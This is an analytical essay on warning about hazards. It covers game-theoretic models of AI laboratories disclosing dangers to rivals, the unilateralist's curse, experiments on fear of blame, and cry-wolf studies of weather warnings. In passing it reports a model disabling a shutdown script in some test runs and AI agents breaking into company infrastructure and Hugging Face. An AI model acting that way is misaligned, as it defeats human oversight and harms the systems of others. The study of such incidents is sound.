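| Rival's belief that a public warning came from an advanced laboratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The reward increases the number of warnings by half. But the rival also responds to a larger share of them, so the share of hazards that end in acceleration rises from 6% to 13.5%. A regulator who looked only at the published warnings would miss this, because the mix of laboratories sending them has not changed.

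Whether this makes an accident more likely depends on how much the precautions achieve. In Ding's example, precautions cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that accelerates raises it by 4. Each warning then lowers the risk by 1 point on average at b = 1.4. At b = 2.1 warnings no longer lower the risk on average, and with a larger reward they raise it. The risk is lowest at half that value, b = 1.05. If the laboratory's own fear of an accident already gives it at least that much reason to warn, the best subsidy is zero.

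Ding finds, more reassuringly, that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident, its voluntary warnings always reduce the risk on average. The laboratory pays for the report and suffers from the rival's response, so it would not warn unless the precautions lowered its own risk by more than the acceleration raised it. This no longer holds if the laboratory gains publicity or legal protection from warning. It can also fail if the precautions mainly protect the laboratory's own users while the acceleration endangers everybody else. The suspicion that companies use warnings as advertising therefore matters even when the warnings are true, because a company that profits from the attention may give a warning that leaves people less safe.

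In this model, confidential reporting reduces accident risk much more than a larger reward does. An advanced laboratory that can report privately will warn in public only if the rival's likely response is mild, so far fewer public warnings cause the rival to accelerate. In Ding's example, adding a confidential channel to a generous subsidy makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. If a government wants to offer rewards or legal protection, it should therefore offer them for confidential reports as well as public ones.

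That result assumes that the rival never learns of a confidential report. The NSA based its encryption warning on private reports from companies it did not name, but few companies could have made such discoveries, so rivals could guess which ones had.

The model also counts against a law requiring laboratories to publish every hazard they find. The rival would then see an unselected sample of reports, 60% of them from advanced laboratories, and would accelerate after every report. On the accident figures above, each report would raise the risk by 1 point.

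The rival's belief stays at exactly 0.4 only because the model has a single rival with a single threshold. If rivals differ in how much acceleration costs them, the belief rises a little with the reward, but larger rewards still bring both more warnings and more acceleration. The results also assume that the rival has a real chance of catching up, since news of an unbeatable lead would discourage it. Warnings in the model reveal only the hazard, but companies often publish performance results with them, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

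Some evidence suggests that laboratories respond quickly to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that outsiders had made a breakthrough. But that was news of a success rather than a warning, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's plans.

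The most important assumption here is that everyone accepts the evidence of danger. Some may not accept it when the hazard is not yet established, and this could make the problem worse. A rival that doubts the danger has less reason to hold back, but may still take the warning as a sign that the sender is ahead.

### Whether danger holds anyone back

In Ding's model, a confirmed hazard gives the rival some reason for caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that in a winner-takes-all race it may give none. Suppose that whichever company deploys a powerful system first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both companies, and an 80% chance of winning everything. If a company expects its rival to deploy, then by waiting it faces the same 20% chance of ruin and otherwise gets nothing. Because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way,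 a warning that the catastrophe would be ten times worse than people thought would not change the company's decision. Tan concludes that even a real disaster, short of extinction, would not stop such a race.

This reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can watch each other, pause and restart, and that both profit until disaster strikes. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer a stable outcome. A warning that convinced both firms that the risk was in the highest range could therefore slow them down, although restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities.

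However, seeing more of a rival's work doesn't always help. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes a related model by researchers at MIT and Columbia, *Racing to Ruin*, in which each firm would like to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. When firms trust each other moderately, quicker detection makes it easier to wait for that confirmation, which can prevent an early halt that would otherwise be possible. The early halt becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

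Tan and the others disagree largely about whether one company's restraint can affect another's. If it can, a warning may work better when every company knows that its rivals have heard it and taken it seriously. A joint briefing for several companies might achieve that, but a private message to one would not.

### Warnings that rivals cannot check

A company usually benefits if its rivals slow down, so when it asks them to, they have reason to wonder whether it is exaggerating the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this suspicion. In its model, two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

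One result is that the laboratories demand too much evidence before they act, because they fear losing their place in the race. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of some systems to lag behind the forces acting on them. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce a joint response. A laboratory may have a higher threshold for acting than for warning. It might sensibly tell others about a 3% risk and still refuse to delay its own model until the risk seemed far higher. A warning can therefore be good even if the laboratory that receives it does nothing.

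The paper also finds that laboratories lose trust in shared evidence when the sender discloses selectively to make a danger look more severe. Suppose, for example, that a dangerous model gives an alarming result in half of all tests and a harmless model does so in 5%. A rival that initially sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous should raise its estimate to about 53% if the laboratory runs a single test and gets an alarming result. But if the laboratory ran twenty tests and published only the worst result, the rival should raise its estimate only to about 15%, because a harmless model would produce at least one alarming result in twenty tests 64% of the time. If the rival doesn't know how many tests there were, it may reasonably assume there were many and ignore the result.

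According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning is most credible to rivals that are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. Combined with Ding's argument, this creates a problem, because rivals with similar models are the best able to check a warning but are also well placed to catch up if it reveals a lead. But if a laboratory has a long lead, nobody else has a model on which to repeat the test.

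*Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) shows that people may ignore a warning even when the person giving it has no rivals and wants only what is best for everyone. Its main example is climate change, but its model covers any activity that benefits each participant and adds to a danger they all share. In the model, an expert knows how severe the danger is and can tell the participants, who cannot check whether the expert is right.

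Suppose there are five firms, and the harm to each could have a severity anywhere from 1 to 4. A firm counts only the harm to itself, so even if it believes the worst, it acts as though the severity is 4. The expert counts the harm to all five, which comes to 5 even in the mildest case. The expert would therefore like the firms to be more cautious than they would ever choose to be, and would have a reason to report the worst case whatever the truth. The firms realise this and disregard the report, even if it is honest. In general, communication fails whenever

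n ≥ worst severity / mildest severity

where n is the number of participants. Under some mild further assumptions, the average severity can replace the worst in this formula. If every severity from 1 to 4 is equally likely, the average is 2.5, and three firms are enough for every warning to fail.

Large groups and narrow uncertainty therefore make warnings less credible. This is fairly encouraging for warnings about AI, at least among the companies themselves. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and opinions about the danger differ enormously, so Colo and Pommey's condition for failure may well not hold. Warnings could still fail, because the condition identifies only some of the cases in which communication fails. A competitor also has a further motive to exaggerate that Colo and Pommey's well-meaning expert lacks.

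The model leaves out several things that make experts more believable, as Colo and Pommey acknowledge. Experts may have reputations to protect, and several experts speaking at the same time may together reveal the truth. The problem also largely disappears if people can verify the evidence and the expert commits in advance to a rule for disclosing it. A researcher with a worrying shutdown test could do something similar by announcing the number of runs beforehand, publishing the result whatever it is, and giving rivals instructions to repeat the test on their own models. This is much harder for an attack on encryption, because the evidence is itself dangerous. An outside examiner who can see the evidence without publishing it may be the best substitute, if rivals trust the examiner.

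### When several people know the same thing

Suppose ten researchers at different laboratories have discovered the same way to make AI models help with a weapon. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each researcher has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they should publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will publish is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each of N people can act alone and has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless, because the person who most overestimates the benefit of publishing decides for everyone.

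"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, which is to become less willing to act alone when others could have acted too. Someone about to publish something that several well-informed people have kept quiet about is probably the most optimistic of them. In one of the paper's examples, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error. Someone who alone can act should do so if the estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and if four can, only if it is about as large as the typical error.

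The same arithmetic applies to people who can block a warning. Suppose a finding ought to be public, but ten people, including co-authors, managers and lawyers, have to approve its publication. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, somebody will block the warning 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it with the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A company with a long approval process may therefore suppress warnings that people need, while a dangerous detail known at many laboratories may become public even though nearly everyone thinks it should not.

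Both figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. Colleagues who read the same transcripts and work for the same employer will often make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance of a wrong decision would stay at 10% however many of them there were. The curse is therefore probably weaker within one laboratory than between several.

People can reduce the problem by sharing their reasons, allowing for it in their own estimates, or letting the group decide by majority vote. In the example of ten researchers, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour publication is in theory about one in 7,000, though shared mistakes would make it much higher in practice. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause some genetic research until they could discuss its safety together.

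One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases combines this problem with a race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Other scientists were doing similar experiments and may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. On this account, his disclosure started Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

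A rule of deferring to the group could prevent valuable disclosures. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that he should not. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection and reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the others. They add that the group whose opinion counts could include the people whom the decision affects, not only those with access.

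If colleagues at an AI company who have seen a test result vote to stay silent about it, their agreement is weak evidence that silence is right, because most of them depend on the company for their income and may own shares in it. An employee would learn more by consulting somebody outside the company who can keep the details secret, ideally somebody who would know whether other laboratories have seen the same thing.

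How much the unilateralist's curse should worry a researcher depends partly on what they plan to reveal. Nobody can withdraw a working method for building a weapon once it is public, so the case for deferring to others is strong. The case is much weaker for a statement that a hazard may exist, especially if only the researcher has the evidence. Then no one else can give the warning, and other researchers' silence doesn't suggest that they decided against it.

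### Predictions that somebody could check

Ding suggests comparing voluntary reports with compulsory ones. If the model is right, a rival should react more strongly to a hazard that a laboratory had to publish than to the same hazard published by choice. Researchers would need to know when the rival had originally planned its next training run, and to distinguish a push for new capabilities from a purely defensive step, such as giving security experts early access. They would also need confidential records of test results to see which laboratories had stayed silent. Collecting enough cases could take years, because there are few frontier laboratories and few serious warnings.

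Colo and Pommey's prediction about group size would be easier to test. An experimenter could give the same expert message to groups of three and groups of thirty playing a game with a shared risk, and see whether people in the larger groups trust it less. Colo and Pommey cite experiments by Lupia in which listeners' beliefs about an expert's interests and knowledge predicted whether they found the expert credible, and taking political loyalties into account did not improve the prediction. This supports the idea that people trust experts less when their interests differ, but not the claim about group size.

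Checking the claim that rivals believe what they can nearly verify would require a record of which companies repeated a published test and whether they then changed their plans. To look for the unilateralist's curse, a company could track whether leaks become more common as more people learn of a finding. Showing that the extra leaks were mistakes would be harder, since people often disagree about that long afterwards. A laboratory game would avoid this problem because the experimenter would set the true value of disclosure.

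Tan's claim that accidents will not slow the race can already be partly checked. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own infrastructure and then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Clark repeats the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI went on training the same model afterwards, and urges the company to say publicly what it did. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and says he has no inside knowledge. Even if Mowshowitz is right, a single case can't show whether OpenAI carried on because of its rivals or because it thought it had fixed the problem.

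## Experiments on why people hesitate to warn

Researchers may keep quiet about a hazard because they are afraid of looking foolish, even when no rival could exploit the news and nobody else could give the warning. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, reported in *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large harms because they expected others to blame them if nothing happened.

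### A 5% chance of a deadly virus

In the first study, 397 people in the US imagined being experts on biological risk who believed there was a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people. If the virus never appeared, the money would be wasted. The researchers told half the participants that the public would know who gave the warning, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Average concern about blame was 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

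The cost-loss rule makes this an easy decision. A $10 billion vaccine is worth buying against a 5% risk if the loss would exceed $200 billion, and two million deaths reach that figure even at $100,000 each. Yet anonymity closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between the named group's average and 7, the top of the scale. Part of the remaining gap may come from people's habit of avoiding the ends of scales, but some participants probably had other reasons to hesitate, such as the 95% chance of wasting $10 billion.

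If people fear being wrong, they should fear it most when the harm is unlikely. Caviola and colleagues tested this by comparing unlikely, severe harms with likely, smaller ones. In one study, 539 people in the US imagined being about to warn of a storm. Some read that the storm was 1% likely but would kill 100 million people, and others that it was 99% likely and would kill one million, so both storms had about a million expected deaths. Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously instead of under their own names. Two further studies put similar comparisons to elected local officials and to AI researchers who had published at leading conferences.

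| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe harm | Likely, smaller harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 people in the US | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| The same people | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 US local officials | Anonymous or signed newspaper article (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The officials imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. According to Caviola and colleagues, they favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss. Their average rating was lower for that loss, so 1 on the scale presumably meant an anonymous article and 5 a signed one. If so, the average official leaned towards signing in both cases, and the small probability weakened that preference only a little.

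The AI researchers imagined warning society and the government over the next five years about dangers such as job losses, suffering AI systems and catastrophes. They worried more about being criticised for raising an unlikely, severe danger than a likelier, less severe one, although the two were equally important to prepare for. Their answers measure worry, so they don't show how many researchers would have stayed silent.

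To keep the expected harm equal, these studies had to make the less likely disasters more severe. A storm that kills 100 million people is far outside anyone's experience, so participants may have expected ridicule just for warning of one, as well as for being wrong. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, similarly argues that scientists who warn of catastrophic risks from new technologies may meet disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. This can happen long before anyone knows whether the warning was right.

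Caviola and colleagues repeated the storm study with 381 people in China. These participants were more willing than the Americans to give up income for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or not. The researchers suggest that people in a more collectivist country may care more about what others think. A public warning may also carry other dangers in China, and the study can't separate these explanations.

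### Blame after the event

People who expect blame for a false alarm are often right, because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Caviola and colleagues illustrate the bias with a gamble that pays $10 if a die shows a four and costs $1 otherwise. It is worth taking because it gains 83 cents on average, but it loses five times out of six, and people who have just lost the dollar may still feel that they chose badly. Onlookers may judge a false alarm more harshly than that, since they helped to pay for the precautions.

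In one experiment, people thought a decision to warn was less justified if the harm had not occurred than if it had. Judges and lawyers showed the same bias, although their work often involves deciding whether someone acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. They may one day have to decide whether an AI researcher had good reason to break a confidentiality agreement.

Still, onlookers can reasonably learn something about a warner from the outcome if the warning was confident. If someone warns of a 5% chance of harm and none occurs, that is almost no evidence that they are an alarmist. But suppose onlookers think a warner is as likely as not to be an alarmist who overstates every probability tenfold. If this person warns of a 90% chance of harm and none occurs, onlookers should then be about 90% sure that the person is an alarmist. When a warner gives no number, people have to guess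 how wrong the warning was.

This may be why stating a probability reduces blame. In another of the experiments, participants judged someone who had warned of a harm that did not occur. They found the person more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had said how likely the harm was. The wording of the probability may matter too. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* recommends positive phrasing, such as "a small chance", over negative phrasing, such as "unlikely", which may make listeners think that the evidence is weak or that experts disagree.

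Some people may do little more than count mistakes when they judge warnings. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) had people put a price on warning signals, and the prices suggested that they did not distinguish between false alarms and misses. If twenty hazards each have a 5% chance of being real, someone who warns of them all will on average be wrong nineteen times, while someone who never mentions them will be wrong once. Anyone who counts both errors equally will think the silent person has better judgment.

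An expert who cares only about reputation would seldom warn of an unlikely harm. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about the expert's ability, or a risky one, which can visibly succeed or fail. If a failure costs the expert F in reputation and a success brings a gain of G, the expert recommends the risky option only when its chance of success is above

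F / (F + G)

Lukyanov and Vlasova have in mind choices such as whether to try an innovative medical procedure. A warning resembles the risky option because it can turn out visibly wrong, while silence usually leaves nothing to check. If a hazard had a 5% chance of being real, warning of it would be worthwhile only if being right gained a researcher at least nineteen times as much reputation as being wrong lost. This comparison leaves out successful warnings that look like false alarms, which make speaking up even less rewarding. It also leaves out the trust that people lose when others discover they stayed silent.

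Lukyanov and Vlasova also show that the most respected experts demand the strongest evidence if failure hurts them more as their reputation grows and the reward for success doesn't grow as fast. This is a problem for an unknown researcher who needs a better-known ally.

A warning may also put a whole group's reputation at risk. The essay *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* suggests that people who see real dangers in AI are probably scared to voice them in case they use up the credibility that others will need to warn of the next danger. Its author was asked whether AI safety researchers had "cried wolf" about an earlier GPT model and was tempted to assure people that they had not, but now thinks this answer was a mistake because it accepts that even one such warning would have been shameful.

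*Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) reports interviews about the harms of forecasting. One interviewee recalled the British politician Nigel Lawson mocking forecasters in a newspaper after they had badly misjudged oil prices. But incentives can also favour alarm. Another interviewee pointed out that people "in the business of alarmism" can lose donations and status when a forecast makes their supporters less afraid. In Caviola and colleagues' scenarios, people didn't stand to gain in this way by warning, so the scenarios can't show how often people warn too readily.

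### Going first

In another study by Caviola and colleagues, people were much more likely to warn of an unlikely, large-scale harm if others had already done so. They would then share the blame if they were wrong. The first warning is therefore the hardest to give, but also the most valuable, because it makes later ones easier.

Caviola and colleagues used a simulation to show how one warning can set off a cascade. People differ in how likely they think the harm is and in how much blame they are willing to risk. Whoever is most convinced or least afraid speaks first. Each warning lowers the risk of blame for the next most willing person, who then speaks too.

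Suppose ten researchers share a worry. One is willing to speak alone, another will speak after one earlier warning, another after two, and so on up to the most timid, who needs nine. All ten will speak. But if the boldest is on leave, none of the others will speak, although they are just as worried. The number of public warnings is therefore a poor guide to how many experts are concerned.

A cascade also tends to begin with the person whose estimate is highest. That person has probably overestimated the danger, so the first figure listeners hear is probably too high. The most optimistic of several people tends to cause the unilateralist's curse for the same reason. Listeners would learn more about the typical view if the researchers all gave their estimates at the same time, before seeing anyone else's. An open letter also spreads the blame, but it hides the differences between its signatories.

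The AI researchers in Caviola and colleagues' study had responded by mid-2024, and public warnings about AI have become far more common since then. A researcher who says today that AI might cause human extinction joins many others who have said so, but someone who finds a new fault in an unreleased model would still be the first to warn about it.

People also influence each other's warnings when they have no reputation to protect. Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020), in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, had 2,480 people play a game for real money in groups of 10 to 60. Players started with $2 and could pay $1 at any time to leave. In half the games a "disaster" struck after 75 seconds, and those who had stayed lost everything. One player in each group knew in advance whether it would strike. Players could send "safe" or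 "danger" signals to four neighbours. Those who escaped the disaster earned 10 cents for every other player who had made the right choice, so players had a reason to be honest.

"Safe" signals spread faster than "danger" signals, and false signals spread about as fast as true ones. Each "safe" signal from a neighbour cut the rate at which a player sent warnings by about 39%. Warnings encouraged further warnings, and each had a larger effect than a "safe" signal, but there were too few of them to spread as fast. When the disaster struck, players in the groups of 20 earned an average of $0.47, instead of the $2.90 each would have earned if everybody had left in time.

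The signals did have benefits. When there was no disaster, far fewer players left needlessly than when they had to decide alone, and groups of 20 were right slightly more often overall. But the signals mostly prevented the cheaper error. Leaving needlessly cost a player $1, and staying through a disaster cost at least $2.

Some people who played the game in a classroom told Shirado and colleagues that they had sent "safe" signals because they took no news as good news. Others had seen the informed player send a "danger" signal, pause and send it again, and had taken the repetition as a sign of doubt. Staff at an AI company could make similar mistakes about a test result. If most of them say they have heard nothing alarming, the person who ran the test may become less willing to object, even though the others have added no evidence.

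### Imagined warnings and real jobs

Most of Caviola and colleagues' evidence comes from people who imagined a situation and rated what they would do. The team has published its data, materials and advance analysis plans so others can check the work, but Caviola's publication list still showed no journal for the paper in May 2026. The main differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest: 0.69 points in the virus study and 0.27 points among the officials. The ratings also don't show how many people would actually speak up.

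Nobody in these studies could lose a job for giving a warning. An employee of an AI company who warns the public may lose a salary and shares worth far more than a quarter of a month's income, so real reluctance may be stronger than the ratings indicate. But someone who has watched a real model misbehave may feel a stronger duty to speak than someone reading about an imaginary virus. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

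Silence from people with careers at stake is hard to interpret. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce black holes that destroyed the Earth. It describes as highly likely that physicists might fear serious reprisals if they spoke about dangers they saw in the machine. That may be true, but the collider has not caused such a disaster so far, and physicists who saw no danger would have been silent too.

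Hospital staff are closer to an AI employee's position, since they have managers and colleagues to worry about. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* surveyed 232 nurses who had failed to report such accidents. About 45% gave strong weight to fear that others would blame them or think them careless, and 42% to fear for their appraisal, contract or promotion. But when asked for the single most important reason, only 12.5% chose blame, slightly fewer than the 13.8% who chose a reporting process that was too long or complicated. Fear may be common without being the deciding reason for silence, and a company could remove some of the other obstacles by shortening a form.

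In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a third of the oncology staff interviewed said they feared the consequences of raising safety concerns, including emotional reactions, damaged relationships and a reputation for being "difficult". Several others thought speaking up was pointless because it had changed nothing before. People can face all of these problems even when they are right. A researcher who delays a product launch may annoy colleagues just as much when the fault is real as when it is imaginary, so more certainty about the hazard would remove only part of the reluctance.

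Caviola and colleagues found that people were more willing to warn when there was objective evidence. Nobody would blame an astronomer for pointing out an asteroid that everyone can see, even if it later missed. Researchers with an unestablished hazard are in a worse position because their evidence is incomplete by definition, but they can still publish the objective part of it. In the shutdown example, other people could read the transcripts and confirm that the model disabled the script in 6 runs out of 100, even if they disagreed about what that meant.

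### Whether to let people warn anonymously

Caviola and colleagues propose systems that would let experts warn the public anonymously. These systems would publish the experts' estimates, arguments and evidence, and describe their expertise and perhaps the type of organisation they work for, but would not name them. The virus study supports part of this proposal, and 58.6% of the nurses who had not reported an accident wanted an anonymous or confidential option.

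However, people may ignore a warning if they can't tell who gave it, and the virus study didn't test this. The researchers assured both groups that important decision-makers would take their warnings seriously. Suppose 60 of 100 worried experts would warn under their own names and 75 would warn anonymously. If everyone used the anonymous system, more warnings would be heeded only if an anonymous warning was more than 80% as likely to be heeded as a signed one. Offering both options would help, although some experts who would have signed might then choose anonymity.

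The audience of an anonymous warning also loses a way to check motives. A warning about a company's model could come from a frightened engineer, a rival or an investor who hopes the share price will fall. *Big bang, low bar* advises decision-makers to listen to experts, insofar as they can identify them, and points out that people with interests at stake may attack a warner's character and motives. Anonymity makes such attacks harder, but it also hides evidence that the warner is an expert.

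Fear of embarrassment also has some value, because it discourages people from raising an alarm before they have checked the evidence. An anonymous warner who is wrong loses no credibility, while other people still bear the burden of the precautions. Participants in Caviola and colleagues' virus study had no evidence to check, because the scenario specified what they believed. The study therefore shows that anonymity would produce more warnings, but not whether the additional warnings would be sound.

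If only five people have seen a test result, an anonymous warning that describes it in enough detail to be convincing may still identify its author. A trusted intermediary could confirm the person's job, check the evidence, and publish a summary that leaves out the identifying details. The public would have to trust the intermediary, but it would at least know whom to hold responsible.

Another of Caviola and colleagues' suggestions avoids some of these problems. An institution could regularly ask all its experts to list the dangers they see, including speculative ones, and estimate how likely each is. Nobody would have to speak up first, and a researcher who mentioned a 5% risk would only be answering a question. The record would also show who had seen no danger, so those judgments could be checked too. Caviola and colleagues did not test this idea, but an AI company could try it with half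 its research teams and compare the hazards that each half reported. Employees might still hold back if their managers read the answers.

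## How audiences respond to false alarms and stated uncertainty

Experts who keep quiet may overestimate how much the public would hold a false alarm against them. In the threshold formula, the loss of credibility from a false alarm is large only if hearing one makes people much less willing to act on the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and most of the evidence about it comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are common and often wrong.

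### Salting the roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, a student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spread salt for $1,000. Not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature reached freezing and nothing otherwise. Salting is the better choice under the cost-loss rule whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

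Most of the students also had advice from a computer program, based on the chance of freezing. The experimenters changed the number of false alarms by varying how high this chance had to be before the program advised salt. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the chance of freezing. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results. In the last three columns of the table, the first figure is for students who saw only the advice and the second is for students who also saw the chance of freezing.

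| Program advised salt at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 | $1,084 / $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 | $1,050 / $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 | $1,033 / $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 | $1,042 / $997 |

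A compliance score of 1 means that students acted in line with the advice no more often than students who never saw it.

False alarms reduced the students' trust and compliance. The 10% program gave nine more false alarms than the 20% program, and its trust rating averaged 2.33 across both groups of students, compared with 2.63 for the 20% program. Average compliance was 1.05, compared with 1.16. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), but it was still out of proportion to the harm. Someone who followed the 10% program every night would have finished only $1,000 poorer than someone who followed the 20% program, because the extra warnings also included two for nights that did freeze.

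Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters could get more people to follow their warnings again by waiting for a higher probability before issuing them. LeClerc tested this in a laboratory, believing that nobody had done so before. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or cost. Trust was also a poor guide to the quality of the advice. The highest trust rating went to the program with a 40% threshold, which missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights and would have left a student who always followed its advice with no money.

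Showing the probability worked better. With the 20% program, it cut the average cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect use of the program would have cost $920, so this was nearly half of the possible improvement. Compliance also rose. Trust rose by a notable amount too, but that increase could have been due to chance.

Every program in this experiment was wrong more than half the time, so the results don't show what happens when a normally reliable source gives its first false alarm. Two of LeClerc's earlier results suggest that first impressions matter a lot. In one, students abandoned a similar program after only three nights on average. In the other, students who began with inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

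### Tornado warnings

Students playing for a few dollars may not behave like families deciding whether to take shelter. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies by place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where false alarms are more common.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the US from 1986 to 2004 with each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that no tornado followed. If the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. This is the most worrying evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because it is based on casualties. But casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Some areas may have storms that are both hard to forecast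 and unusually dangerous, which would produce the same pattern.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. Based on the published figures, a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing.

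But the people interviewed had little idea how often their local warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. Their ratings also did not predict what they did.

Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about their result, with good reason. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part. And because the 804 interviews covered just 17 events, the false-alarm ratio could take at most 17 values. Any other difference between those events, such as the time of day or how violent the storm looked, could be mistaken for an effect of false alarms.

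Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people online in twelve southeastern US states and found no evidence that false alarms made them less likely to act on tornado warnings. The share of warnings that were false alarms in respondents' counties averaged 87% to 88%. Respondents' estimates averaged 39% and were unrelated to the actual share. The actual share did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, but those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and 38% said they would second-guess it.

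### Why the tornado studies disagree

If Lim and colleagues missed a real effect, it is probably small. Their margins of error are consistent with a fall of up to about 6% in the odds of acting when the false-alarm ratio rises by 10 points. The best estimate from Trainor and colleagues is three times that.

A better explanation is that the researchers surveyed different places in different ways. Nearly all the southeastern counties had high false-alarm ratios, and about 30% of the people surveyed lived where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Residents may not notice whether 85% of warnings are false or all of them are. The ratios are also unstable. The average county had only about 13 warnings in five years, so a single tornado would change its ratio by about 8 percentage points. Memory may matter too, because Trainor's team asked about a storm from a few weeks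 earlier, whereas the southeastern surveys asked about past tornadoes in general, which gave people more chance to remember themselves as more careful than they were.

People who follow the weather closely probably notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often, which may explain the odd link between perceived false alarms and taking action. If so, the surveys don't show that false alarms make anybody more careful.

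Perceived and actual false alarm ratios differ partly because people disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few said forecasters had lied to them. About 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions. The National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, does not tell the public afterwards when a warning was false or why, so people must decide for themselves. Those who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may therefore affect how many false alarms people think they have heard, as well as being affected by it.

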